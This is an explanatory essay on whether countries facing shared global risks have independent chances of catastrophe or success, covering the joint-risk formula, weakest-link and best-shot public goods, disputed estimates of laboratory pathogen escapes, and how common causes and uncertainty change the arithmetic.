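# Do 195 countries facing the same risks have independent chances of good or bad outcomes?

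## What the question asks and which cases it covers

The world has about 195 countries, and some dangers threaten all of them at once, such as a new infectious disease, the accidental explosion of a nuclear weapon, or a warming climate. There is no world government to decide how to meet these dangers, so each state decides for itself, and a mistake or discovery in one may change the fate of the rest. Probability theory, game theory and the study of international relations all bear on how much the number of separate actors matters, and on whether having more of them makes it more likely that one causes a catastrophe or that one finds a way to avert it. An actor here is a state or other body that decides for itself and can cause or avert the outcome in question.

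One might expect at least some of 195 countries working on a problem to get it right. The geographer Jared Diamond makes this kind of argument about technology in *How to Get Rich*. In his telling, Columbus asked for ships in Italy, France and Portugal, then from two Spanish dukes and the Spanish crown, and got them only on his seventh attempt. Columbus "had many different chances" because Europe was fragmented, whereas in China one emperor's decision abolished clocks across the whole country. The same reasoning can apply to bad outcomes. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow held it as certain as any statistical truth that if enough different states make enough nuclear weapons, some of the weapons will blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness".

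Both arguments depend on the assumption that each additional country is an independent chance, like another draw in a lottery. Diamond's own story about Columbus fits that assumption poorly. Columbus's seven attempts to find a patron were not independent, because the patrons who turned him down all thought the plan was stupid, and the court that finally paid had refused him once before.

### Where the number 195 comes from

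The 195 countries are the 193 member states of the United Nations and two non-member states that attend the General Assembly as permanent observers. The newest member is South Sudan, admitted in July 2011 (United Nations, 2022). The observers are the Holy See and the State of Palestine, which the Assembly gave that status in November 2012 (United Nations, *Non-Member-States*). This count is a convention, and it leaves out Taiwan, Kosovo, the Sahrawi Republic, the Cook Islands and Niue, which many people count as states (WorldAtlas, *Which Countries Are Not Members Of The United Nations?*). China and Russia, which hold vetoes, have kept Taiwan and Kosovo out of the United Nations, as the broadcaster RFE/RL reported when South Sudan joined.

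Adding or removing a few countries hardly changes any calculation. It matters far more that most of the 195 cannot cause or prevent most of the outcomes at issue. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and few countries could build a missile system to deflect an asteroid. Every country contributes to climate change, but Jonathan Anomaly (2009) observes in his review *Why Cooperate?* that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make a difference.

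A country also needs a reason to act, as well as the ability. The economist Scott Barrett explains when a country has one in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Suppose a discovery costs C and would benefit every country, and B₁ is the benefit to the country that gains most. If B₁ is greater than C, that country has reason to pay for the discovery alone, and every other country benefits too. If C is greater than B₁ but smaller than the total benefit to all countries, the world would gain from the discovery, but no single country has reason to pay for it. Barrett thinks the United States met the condition for polio vaccines. No country meets it for tropical diseases that don't affect rich countries, so work on these diseases depends on joint funding or aid. A world of 195 countries may therefore make only one serious attempt at solving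 a problem, or none.

### Independence and common causes

Imagine that every country throws a die once a year and that a six means catastrophe. The per-country probability, written p, is the chance that a given country brings about the catastrophe in a stated period. Here it is one in six per year. If each country throws its own die, the throws are independent, which means that knowing the result in one country does not change the probability of any result in another.

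Now suppose one person throws a single die each year, and every country takes the number that comes up. Each country's chance of a six is still one in six, so watching one country would not show whether the die was shared. Over many years, the average number of countries with a six is also the same, 32.5 out of 195. But with separate dice, the yearly count is between about 22 and 43 in nineteen years out of twenty, and it is almost never zero. With the shared die, it is zero in five years out of six and 195 in the sixth.

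The shared die is an extreme form of common cause, a single fact or event that raises or lowers the probability of a bad outcome in many countries at once. In a milder form, each country throws its own die, but all the dice come from one factory that may have weighted them. A run of sixes in the first few countries would then raise the probability of the same bad result in the others, even though no throw affects another.

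"Facing the same risks" can mean that the probability p is the same in every country, as it is for 195 fair dice on 195 tables, or that one event determines the outcome for all of them. Only the second meaning rules out independence. Countries' outcomes can also match without an outside cause, because each country takes account of what the others do. Barrett's example is which side of the road people drive on. If governments chose at random, about half the world's countries would drive on the left, with no geographic pattern. But countries that share a land border rarely differ, and Gibraltar in 1929 and Sweden in 1967 changed sides to reduce accidents in cross-border traffic.

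### Harm that stays at home and harm that spreads

How reassuring it is to have many independent countries depends on how far the damage from one country's failure spreads. Diamond mentions European princes who suppressed printing for a time. Their subjects were worse off, but presses kept running in neighboring principalities, and printing could later return from there. When harm stays inside borders, having many independent countries makes it more likely that some escape it but also that some suffer it, so this is reassuring about the world as a whole but not about any particular country.

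Infectious disease is different because it can spread from one country to others. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) broke out in China, the authorities kept the outbreak secret, and other countries lost time to prepare. Barrett writes that the disease had spread around the world within weeks. Drug resistance spreads the same way, but more slowly. If one country uses antibiotics carelessly, resistant bacteria can develop there and travel with people and goods to countries that used antibiotics well. Each additional independent country is one more place where this kind of harm can start, so a larger number of countries makes it more likely that all of them are hit.

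Nature only partly determines the border between the two kinds. Rich countries eliminated smallpox at home long before it disappeared elsewhere, so in one sense they had confined the harm to other countries. But they had to keep vaccinating their own people for as long as the virus survived anywhere.

### The weakest link and the best shot

Economists have a vocabulary for this, which they developed for public goods, things that benefit everyone, including those who did not contribute. They usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each member of a community contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are possible and matter in practice. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest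 contribution, as when any one person's effort may win a single prize for everyone.

Hirshleifer wrote about quantities, but his rules also apply to events. Let xᵢ be 1 if country i succeeds and 0 if it fails. In a weakest-link case the outcome is the minimum of the xᵢ, which is 1 only if every country succeeds, so one country's failure is enough to harm all. In a best-shot case the outcome is the maximum, which is 1 if any country succeeds, so one country's success is enough to benefit all. Snow's fear has the weakest-link form, because the good is a world without nuclear explosions and any armed state can spoil it. Diamond's hope has the best-shot form.

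Barrett applied the scheme to states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). He calls the best-shot cases "single best efforts" and puts "aggregate efforts" between the two extremes. Climate change belongs in that middle group because the outcome depends on total emissions, so other countries can make up for one country's lapse.

Polio vaccine is his example of a good that one country can supply. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin each developed a vaccine in the United States, with money from a private charity, the March of Dimes, and the whole world now uses their work. It did not matter that nearly every other country had produced nothing. (It did not matter either that the decisive funder was no government, which is why the definition of an actor has to leave room for bodies other than states.)

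Smallpox eradication is the standard weakest-link example because it required every country to eliminate the disease, which killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967. If each of today's 195 countries had the same independent chance of eliminating a disease, that chance would have to be above 99.6 per cent for the campaign to have even odds of success. It is therefore not surprising that the attempts to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria all failed, or that the smallpox campaign nearly did. According to the preface to the volume containing Barrett's chapter, the smallpox campaign may have succeeded only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war.

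Yet the countries in the smallpox campaign were not independent. The virus had no animal host, which improved every country's prospects at once. In the campaign against yellow fever, researchers found that monkeys in Brazil carried the virus, a problem that work in other countries could not overcome. Money also linked the countries in the smallpox campaign, since some of the poorest could not have finished the task alone and others paid for part of it. Barrett, using estimates by the campaign's historians, puts the benefit at about $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, that has a present value of $45 billion, or 459 times the $98 million of international assistance. This ratio leaves out what the affected countries spent themselves, which Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* puts at $200 million. Including that sum lowers the ratio to about 150 to 1.

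The rule that applies may also change how hard each country tries. Hirshleifer showed that, in theory, a community falls less short of the ideal amount of a public good under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can rely on others to make up for their own neglect, than under the best-shot rule, where each can hope that somebody else will do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in laboratory experiments. Governments may behave differently from the participants in those experiments. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, notes that raising money for the smallpox campaign was difficult, even though by this theory the aid should not have suffered from free riding.

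Many real cases lie between the extremes. In *Weak Links, Good Shots*, Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's two rules as the ends of a range. Between them are "weaker link" and "better shot" cases, where the poorest or strongest contribution counts for more than the others but does not determine the outcome alone. One event can also fall under both rules, depending on whose outcome is judged. One willing court was enough to bring success to Europeans who wanted a route across the Atlantic and conquest to the peoples of the Americas.

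The table below uses the dice example again. A six stands for a catastrophe in the first two rows and a life-saving discovery in the third.

| Case | What decides the world's fate | 195 separate dice | One die for all | Many independent countries are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stays inside borders | All are hit only if every country throws a six | Practically impossible | 1 in 6 | a safeguard |
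| Harm reaches everyone (weakest-link) | All are hit if any country throws a six | Practically certain | 1 in 6 | a hazard |
| Benefit reaches everyone (best-shot) | All are saved if any country throws a six | Practically certain | 1 in 6 | a safeguard |

A common cause that ties countries together is therefore unwelcome where harm is local or where the world is waiting for a discovery, because it removes the variety the world relies on. In a weakest-link case, the same tie can protect the world if it does not raise p. Whether an outcome is "practically certain" depends heavily on p, however. If each country's chance were one in ten thousand instead of one in six, 195 independent countries would produce at least one catastrophe, or one discovery, only about 2 per cent of the time.

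## How risk adds up if countries are independent

The figure of about 2 per cent for 195 countries comes from a short formula, which is easiest to derive by working out the chance that nothing goes wrong in any country.

If a country causes a catastrophe with probability p, it avoids one with probability 1 − p. Two independent countries both avoid one with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Strictly speaking, the second factor is the chance that the second country stays safe given that the first one did, and it equals 1 − p only because the two are independent. Each further country adds another factor, so all N countries stay safe with probability (1 − p)^N. Either every country stays safe or at least one does not, so the joint risk is:

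P(at least one catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 195 countries independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 86 per cent, because 0.99 to the power 195 is about 0.14. If each country's chance is 0.1 per cent, the total risk is about 18 per cent. If only nine countries can cause the catastrophe, as with nuclear weapons, a 1 per cent chance for each gives a total risk of about 9 per cent.

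Adding the risks gives 195 times 1 per cent, or 195 per cent, which cannot be a probability but means an average of 1.95 catastrophes a year. Some years would have three or four and others none, so the chance of at least one is lower than the sum. When p is very small, years with two catastrophes are so rare that the sum is close to the chance of at least one. For example, 195 times 0.01 per cent is 1.95 per cent, and the formula gives 1.93 per cent.

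Under the formula, keeping the joint risk at or below R means each country's p must be no more than 1 − (1 − R)^(1/N). For a joint risk of 1 per cent, that limit is about 1 in 19,400 with 195 countries and about 1 in 900 with nine.

### Unequal countries

Countries do not all have the same p, and the derivation does not need them to. If country i has probability pᵢ, the joint risk is one minus the product of all the chances of staying safe:

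1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

Suppose that 190 careful countries each have a 0.01 per cent chance of a bad outcome each year, and five reckless ones each have a 5 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of the 195 has a bad outcome in a given year is 24.1 per cent. For the five reckless countries alone, it is 22.6 per cent. Halving the risk in all 190 careful countries lowers the total to 23.4 per cent, while halving it in the five reckless ones lowers it to 13.5 per cent.

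The average chance does not show that nearly all the danger in the example lies in five countries. That average is about 0.14 per cent, and 195 countries that each had this chance would have a joint risk of 23.6 per cent. This is close to the correct total but slightly below it, because unequal countries always have a slightly higher joint risk than equal ones with the same average.

A country's p may itself come from the formula. If each laboratory of some kind has a 0.2 per cent chance of an accident each year, a country with ten of them has about a 2 per cent chance of at least one accident a year, even if it runs each laboratory as carefully as a country with a single one.

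### Repeated years

Most people want the world to stay safe for longer than a year. If outcomes are independent across both countries and years, N countries over T years behave like N × T separate draws. The chance of at least one bad outcome is then 1 − (1 − p)^(N×T), where p is each country's chance of a bad outcome in a given year.

| Yearly chance per country | 9 countries, 1 year | 9 countries, 50 years | 195 countries, 1 year | 195 countries, 50 years |
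|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 99% | 86% | Practically certain |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 36% | 18% | Practically certain |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 4% | 2% | 62% |
| 0.001% | 0.009% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 9% |

Independence between years is a separate assumption, and it may fail even if countries are independent of each other. A government may tighten its rules after an accident, or grow careless after decades without one. In both cases, what happened in earlier years changes the chance of an accident in the next.

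A long quiet period is also only limited evidence that a country's risk is low. A country with a yearly risk of 3 per cent still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe, so a quiet century hardly rules out a risk of that size. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials without an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A country would therefore need some 58,000 quiet years to show from its own record that its risk was below 1 in 19,400 a year.

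### One success, or 195

The arithmetic is the same for good outcomes. If each of 195 countries has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding a cure this year, the chance that at least one finds it is 86 per cent. Each additional country adds less than the one before. The first 69 countries bring the chance to 50 per cent, the next 69 raise it to 75 per cent, and the last 57 add only 11 percentage points. If ten countries make a serious attempt and the rest wait for them, which is likely on Barrett's account of incentives, the chance is just under 10 per cent.

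If every country must complete a task and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of success, the chance that all 195 succeed is 0.99^195, or about 14 per cent. If each has a 99.9 per cent chance, the chance that all succeed rises to about 82 per cent.

Time can help with such tasks if countries keep what they achieve. Suppose each country has a 50 per cent chance of eliminating a disease each year, and that elimination is permanent. The chance that all 195 succeed in the first year is effectively zero. It is only 0.2 per cent after five years but rises to 83 per cent after ten, because each country has had up to ten attempts and needs only one to succeed. In the table above, by contrast, each additional year brought another chance of disaster.

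### Estimates of laboratory escapes

In the debate over potential pandemic pathogens, scientists have used the formula to estimate the chance that a dangerous virus escapes from a laboratory. These pathogens are microbes that would probably spread easily among people and kill many of them but are not yet circulating. Some laboratories have altered bird flu viruses so that they pass through the air between ferrets, partly to learn which mutations to look out for in nature. Most of this work takes place at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second strictest of four levels, with extra precautions. Here the formula treats each laboratory, rather than each country, as a separate source of risk, and the laboratories may be in the same country or in different ones. The problem still has the weakest-link form because one escape could start a pandemic everywhere.

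Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, took their value of p from American records. A report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) covered an average of 292 registered laboratories over seven years, or 2,044 laboratory-years. It listed four undetected or unreported infections among workers in BSL-3 laboratories. Klotz and Sylvester counted each one as an escape, because an infected worker can carry the microbe out of the laboratory. Four escapes in 2,044 laboratory-years is about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year.

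They then assumed that ten laboratories would do the bird flu research for ten years. That makes 100 laboratory-years, and 1 − 0.998^100 is 18 per cent. Raising 0.998 to the power of 100 assumes that the laboratory-years are independent, which would be wrong if, for example, several laboratories relied on the same faulty equipment.

The measured rate is based on only four events, so statistical uncertainty allows a true rate between about 0.05 and 0.5 per cent, which would put the result between about 5 and 40 per cent. The 2,044 laboratory-years also include BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, because the CDC did not supply separate figures, so the rate for BSL-3 alone must be higher than 0.2 per cent. But an infection would have to spread beyond the worker to cause a pandemic. The CDC received reports of 11 laboratory infections in those seven years, and none of them spread to another person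 (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013, *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*).

For their worst case, Klotz and Sylvester took a higher p from a government risk assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. The assessment put the chance of a release of foot-and-mouth virus at about 70 per cent over 50 years, or 2.4 per cent a year. A hundred laboratory-years is two 50-year periods, so the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.3², or 91 per cent. The government later cut its 50-year estimate to 0.11 per cent, which by the same method gives 0.2 per cent. A committee of the National Research Council rejected the lower estimate, partly because of "inappropriate treatment of dependencies", meaning the assessors had mishandled the links between different failures.

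Klotz and Sylvester estimated the chance of a pandemic by multiplying the 91 per cent chance of an escape by 30 per cent, the top of a modelled range that starts at 1 per cent, to get 27 per cent. This is too low on their own assumptions. A p of 2.4 per cent implies an average of 2.4 escapes in 100 laboratory-years, but they multiplied as if there could be only one. If each escape had a separate 30 per cent chance of starting a pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic would be about 51 per cent. This correction does not make the worst case more plausible, because its p comes from a single disputed assessment of a different virus.

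Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used the same four infections to estimate the risk for one laboratory in one year. They multiplied the 0.2 per cent chance of an infection by the chance that an infection leads to global spread, for which model estimates ranged from 5 to 60 per cent. The result is a risk of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year. This calculation doesn't assume that infection and spread are independent, because the second number is already the chance of spread given an infection. Applying the result to many laboratories does require assuming that their risks are independent. For the 100 laboratory-years that Klotz and Sylvester assumed, the risk is between 1 and about 10 per cent.

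As a check, Lipsitch and Inglesby used records from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, whose BSL-3 laboratories had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about one for every 100 years of full-time work by one person, which gives a pandemic risk of 0.05 to 0.6 per cent per worker per year. They put the possible death toll at 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower figure looks like a slip, because their lowest inputs, a virus that infects 24 per cent of 7 billion people and kills 1 per cent of those infected, give about 17 million deaths. That total also fits better with their estimate of at least 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

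Both pairs of authors relied on American accident rates, although other countries also do this research. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that the risk could be higher where standards are less strict. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the risk for the whole world. They began with a report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in such research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research is American. The result is 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year, or between 1.6 and 55 per cent over a century if each year's risk is independent. Multiplying by four assumes that research abroad is as dangerous as research in the United States.

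### Fouchier's reply

Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam does this kind of research, thought these estimates were far too high because they ignored the precautions in laboratories like his. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he pointed out that none of the 11 infections in the CDC's records involved a virus. About 10,000 people a year had access to the registered laboratories, or 70,000 person-years over seven years, so he set the starting risk at less than 1 in 70,000 per person per year. He then reduced it for each safeguard. The table follows his calculation, using the higher end of his range.

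| Step | Multiplied by | Basis | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker catches a virus | | No case in 70,000 person-years | 1 in 70,000 |
| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | 0.1 | Assumption | 1 in 700,000 |
| Vaccination | 0.35 | Studies of ordinary flu vaccine | 1 in 2 million |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 0.2 | Studies of drug treatment | 1 in 10 million |
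| The infection spreads to others | 0.6 | Earlier models | 1 in 17 million |
| Vaccinated, treated worker sheds less virus | 0.01 | Assumption | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| Quarantine | 0.01 | One contact instead of about 100 | 1 in 170 billion |
| Virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 0.5 | Assumption, based on ferret experiments | 1 in 330 billion |

Ten people had access to the laboratory, so Fouchier concluded that an infection would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

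Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected to nearly every line of Fouchier's calculation. They noted that under the 3/n rule, no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15 per cent, which is hardly lower than the 0.2 per cent they had used. Fouchier's person-years also count everyone with permission to enter, however little time they spent inside. They called Fouchier's factors of 10 and 100 for the safeguards arbitrary, and thought that vaccination and drugs would reduce the spread of virus by a factor of 5 to 8 at best. They also said that Fouchier was counting some of the protection twice, because many workers in the original records had already had vaccines and prompt treatment.

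Their most damaging objection concerns independence, although they do not use the word. Multiplying the factors assumes that when one safeguard fails, the others still work as well as usual. But antiviral drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure, and all of Fouchier's precautions depend on the virus staying in his laboratory. In three incidents at the CDC, staff sent out material they wrongly believed was harmless or free of a dangerous flu virus, so the people who received it had no reason to take special care. If one infection in a hundred went unnoticed, and the reductions for shedding and quarantine did not apply to it, the chance that an infection spreads would be about 0.3 per cent, a hundred times Fouchier's figure.

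Mistakes of this sort are common. In *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019), Klotz reported that human error caused 67 per cent of the incidents that might have exposed BSL-3 workers in one set of American data, and 79 per cent in another.

Fouchier had estimated that a worker in his laboratory would catch the virus less than once in a million years. *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape* (Klotz, 2015) showed that at a rate of one in a million per year, the chance of at least one infection within a million years is 63 per cent. Klotz then applied the formula to 30 laboratories, a number he called a reasonable guess, over ten years. The chance of at least one escape was 45 per cent at the CDC rate, 5.8 per cent at a tenth of that rate, and 0.03 per cent if all 30 were as safe as Fouchier thought his own was.

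Klotz considered it highly unlikely that all the laboratories were as safe as Fouchier estimated his own in Rotterdam to be. If 29 of them matched Fouchier's figure and one had the ordinary CDC rate, the formula for unequal risks gives about a 2 per cent chance of an escape in ten years, compared with 0.03 per cent if they all matched it. So even if Fouchier was right about Rotterdam, his estimate is of very little use for judging the risk to the world.

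Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) observed in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* that the two sides used the same simple model for the same risk, yet their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Lipsitch and Inglesby have the better case on the safeguards, because Fouchier's result depends on several large reductions in risk that nobody had measured and that could fail together. Their own range is still wide, and they based their figure for p on four infections, none with a flu virus.

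### How many laboratories and how many escapes

Later counts have not settled the value of N. The same 2019 article counted at least 14 laboratories, most of them in Asia, working on bird flu that can spread between mammals. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) found 57 laboratories that describe themselves as BSL-3+, where this type of flu virus is the most common subject of study. It also found little or no research on whether their extra precautions make them safe enough, which is relevant to Fouchier's assumed factor of ten. If each laboratory has a 0.2 per cent chance of an escape each year, the chance of at least one escape in ten years is 24 per cent for 14 laboratories and 68 per cent for 57, though not all of the 57 make viruses more transmissible.

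The King's College report also counted 51 BSL-4 laboratories in operation, three under construction and 15 planned, across 27 countries in all. Ordinary BSL-3 laboratories number in the thousands, but CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* notes that nobody has a complete list.

*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate by Klotz that the 14 bird flu laboratories have a 15.8 per cent chance of an escape over five years and about a 2.5 per cent chance of a pandemic. The paper gives his yearly rate as 0.3 per cent per laboratory, but that would produce a five-year chance of 19 per cent, so the unrounded rate must have been nearer 0.25. In the paper's own simulations of a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, one infected worker started an outbreak of at least 50 cases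 42 per cent of the time. Testing staff once a week cut this to between 20 and 30 per cent, depending on how good the tests were and how quickly infected workers went into isolation.

Like the lists of laboratories, records of past accidents are incomplete. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found published reports of 309 infected people and 16 escapes, including three of the SARS virus and one of H5N1 bird flu. If there were 3,000 high-containment laboratories throughout that period, 16 escapes would mean a yearly rate of about 0.02 per cent per laboratory, a tenth of the figure that Klotz and Sylvester used. But many accidents never appear in published reports. A newer review that runs to 2024, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues,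 2025), found 712 infections.

The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections in the earlier review, and China for 11. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents at all, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, so these counts don't show that American laboratories are the most dangerous. Most countries therefore have no measured p to put into the formula, and worldwide estimates have to be based on p from the few countries that keep records.

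## What shared causes do to the calculation

A worldwide estimate depends on p and on an assumption about the links between countries, which can matter just as much. If 195 countries each have a 1 per cent risk, the joint risk is 86 per cent only if they are independent. Links between them can lower it to 1 per cent, even though each country's own risk stays the same.

For example, suppose every country adopts a new technology and nobody knows whether it is dangerous. It is equally likely to be harmless, which makes p zero in every country, or dangerous, which makes p 2 per cent in every country. Each country's risk is still 1 per cent, the average of the two. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is 98 per cent if the technology is dangerous and zero if it is harmless, so the joint risk is 49 per cent.

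A greater but less likely danger lowers the joint risk further. If there is a one-in-ten chance that p is 10 per cent everywhere, and p is otherwise zero, the joint risk is about 10 per cent. If all countries fail together or not at all, as with the shared die, the joint risk is 1 per cent.

| Link between countries | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Average number of catastrophes per year | Average number in a year that has any |
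|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 86% | 1.95 | 2.3 |
| p is 0 or 2% for all, with equal chance | 49% | 1.95 | 4.0 |
| One-in-ten chance that p is 10% for all, otherwise 0 | 10% | 1.95 | 19.5 |
| All fail together | 1% | 1.95 | 195 |

As with the dice, the links change how catastrophes bunch together but not their average number. When they bunch more, fewer years have a catastrophe, but more countries fail in the years that do.

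Whether bunching helps depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If one escaped virus is enough to start a pandemic, a second escape in the same year adds little, so bunching makes the world safer. If the damage from each failure just adds up, bunching makes no difference on average. Bunching makes things worse if harm grows faster than the number of failures, for instance because countries that would have sent help now need it themselves.

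*Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2009) examines how expensive it can be to overlook links between events when planners know only the probability of each one. In one problem, each of n customers has an even chance of needing one unit of supply. The first n − 1 units bought in advance cost 1 each, and each missing unit costs 2^n. With ten customers, a planner who assumes independence buys nine units and expects a total cost of 10, because the chance that all ten customers need a unit is only 1 in 1,024. If instead all ten need a unit half the time and none do otherwise, the same decision costs 521 on average, compared with 12 for buying ten units in advance.

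### Averaging over an unknown p

The two middle rows of the table use what statisticians call a mixture model. It combines several possible worlds, each with its own p, and countries are independent within each world. The joint risk in such a model is never higher than for independent countries with the same average p.

The chance that no country fails is (1 − p)^N. With 195 countries, this chance is 1 when p is zero, 0.14 when p is 1 per cent, and 0.02 when p is 2 per cent. Lowering p from 1 per cent to zero therefore adds 0.86 to the chance of a safe year, while raising it to 2 per cent subtracts only 0.12. If p is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent, the average chance of a safe year is 0.51, compared with 0.14 if p is known to be 1 per cent.

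A theorem called Jensen's inequality extends this to any convex curve, meaning one that bends upward like a hanging chain. The average height of such a curve at several points is never lower than its height at the average point. Applied to the chance of no catastrophe, it gives:

E[(1 − p)^N] ≥ (1 − E[p])^N

E is the average over the possible values of p. The left side is the chance of no catastrophe when all countries share an unknown p, and the right side is the chance for independent countries that each have the average p. The two sides are equal only if there is a single country or p is known exactly.

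This is consistent with the earlier result that unequal countries have a slightly higher joint risk than equal ones with the same average. In that example, some countries were reckless while others were careful, so there was always a country likely to cause a catastrophe. In a mixture, p is either high for every country or low for every country.

Using an average rate produces a larger error as the number of chances grows. In the dispute about laboratory escapes, someone who could not decide between Fouchier and his critics might give even odds to an escape rate of 0.2 per cent a year and to a rate of practically zero. The average rate is then 0.1 per cent. For 100 laboratory-years, putting this average into the formula gives a 9.5 per cent chance of an escape, while the correct answer is 9.1 per cent. For 57 laboratories over 50 years, the average gives 94 per cent, but the correct answer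 is just under 50 per cent. Adding more laboratories could not raise the chance above 50 per cent, because there is an even chance that the rate is practically zero.

### Learning from other countries' outcomes

In the example of the new technology, nothing passes from one country to another. Someone who knew how dangerous the technology was could treat the countries' outcomes as independent, but someone who didn't know could not, as with the dice from one factory. For the person who didn't know, a catastrophe in one country would prove that the technology is dangerous and double the estimated risk in every other country, from 1 to 2 per cent. Uncertainty about whether something is dangerous at all is therefore a common cause in its own right.

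A year without a bad outcome is also evidence about whether the technology is dangerous. If all 195 countries get through the first year safely, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 50 to about 2 per cent, and so does the joint risk for the following year. If the countries were independent and p were known to be 1 per cent, the joint risk for the following year would still be 86 per cent.

The 49 per cent figure is the right one for a government that has to decide before anyone finds out whether the technology is harmless or almost certain to cause a catastrophe somewhere. Each possibility would give a different figure, but the government cannot use either without knowing which is true.

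David Johnston's blog post *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* makes the same point about years instead of countries. He was responding to an article that took experts' estimate of about a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next year and derived a chance of more than 50 per cent over a century. Johnston argues that this treats the estimate like the known bias of a coin, which nobody would revise however many times the coin was flipped. A forecaster who saw 50 years without nuclear war might well lower the estimate. With a deliberately high yearly risk of 5 per cent, the coin-flip model gives only a 0.6 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for 100 years, while a model that reduces the estimated risk after each year without war gives 17 per cent. With inputs he considers more realistic, the chance of war within the century is 76 per cent in the coin-flip model and 57 per cent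 in the other.

Johnston's model holds the unknown yearly risk constant. A commenter on his post points out that this is doubtful over long periods, because the underlying risk changes. For countries too, it matters a great deal whether the common cause is permanent. If the technology is permanently either harmless or dangerous, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 50 per cent, hardly more than in the first year. But if the common cause is something like the weather, which makes p either zero or 2 per cent afresh each year, a quiet year gives no information about the next one, and the ten-year chance is 99.9 per cent.

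### The highest and lowest possible risk

Often nobody knows how the countries are linked. Even then, the joint risk cannot be lower than the largest single pᵢ, because a catastrophe in that country already counts as at least one. Nor can it be higher than the sum of all the pᵢ, which counts a year with two catastrophes twice. Since no probability exceeds 1, the limits are:

largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ the smaller of 1 and p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

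The upper limit goes back to the logician George Boole in 1854, and Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, note that it holds however the risks depend on one another. For 195 countries with a 1 per cent risk each, the limits are 1 and 100 per cent, too wide a range to be much help. The limits are more useful when the individual risks add up to a small total. For nine countries with a 1 per cent risk each, the joint risk must be between 1 and 9 per cent, and independence gives 8.6 per cent. For the 190 careful countries and five reckless ones, the limits are 5 and 26.9 per cent, and independence gives 24.1 per cent. In both cases, independence gives a joint risk close to the upper limit.

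The chance of a catastrophe somewhere can exceed the independent figure only if there is negative dependence, which means that a failure in one country makes failures elsewhere less likely. Suppose the 195 countries draw lots each year to decide which of them will host an experiment that is certain to fail catastrophically. Each country's risk is 1 in 195, or about 0.5 per cent, but a catastrophe somewhere is certain. If the countries were independent and each had the same risk, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere would be only 63 per cent.

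This is about the largest error that negative dependence can cause. Agrawal and colleagues proved that, whatever the individual probabilities, dependence can raise the chance of at least one event to at most e/(e − 1) times the independent figure, or about 1.58 times. Assuming independence can overstate the chance by much more. If each of 195 countries has a 1 per cent risk and they all fail together, it overstates the chance of at least one failure by a factor of 86.

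A common cause can produce negative dependence if it pushes countries in opposite directions. Suppose a dangerous industry will settle in one half of the world or the other, with even odds, and that p is 2 per cent where it settles and zero elsewhere. The joint risk is then 86.1 per cent, only slightly above the 85.9 per cent for independent countries.

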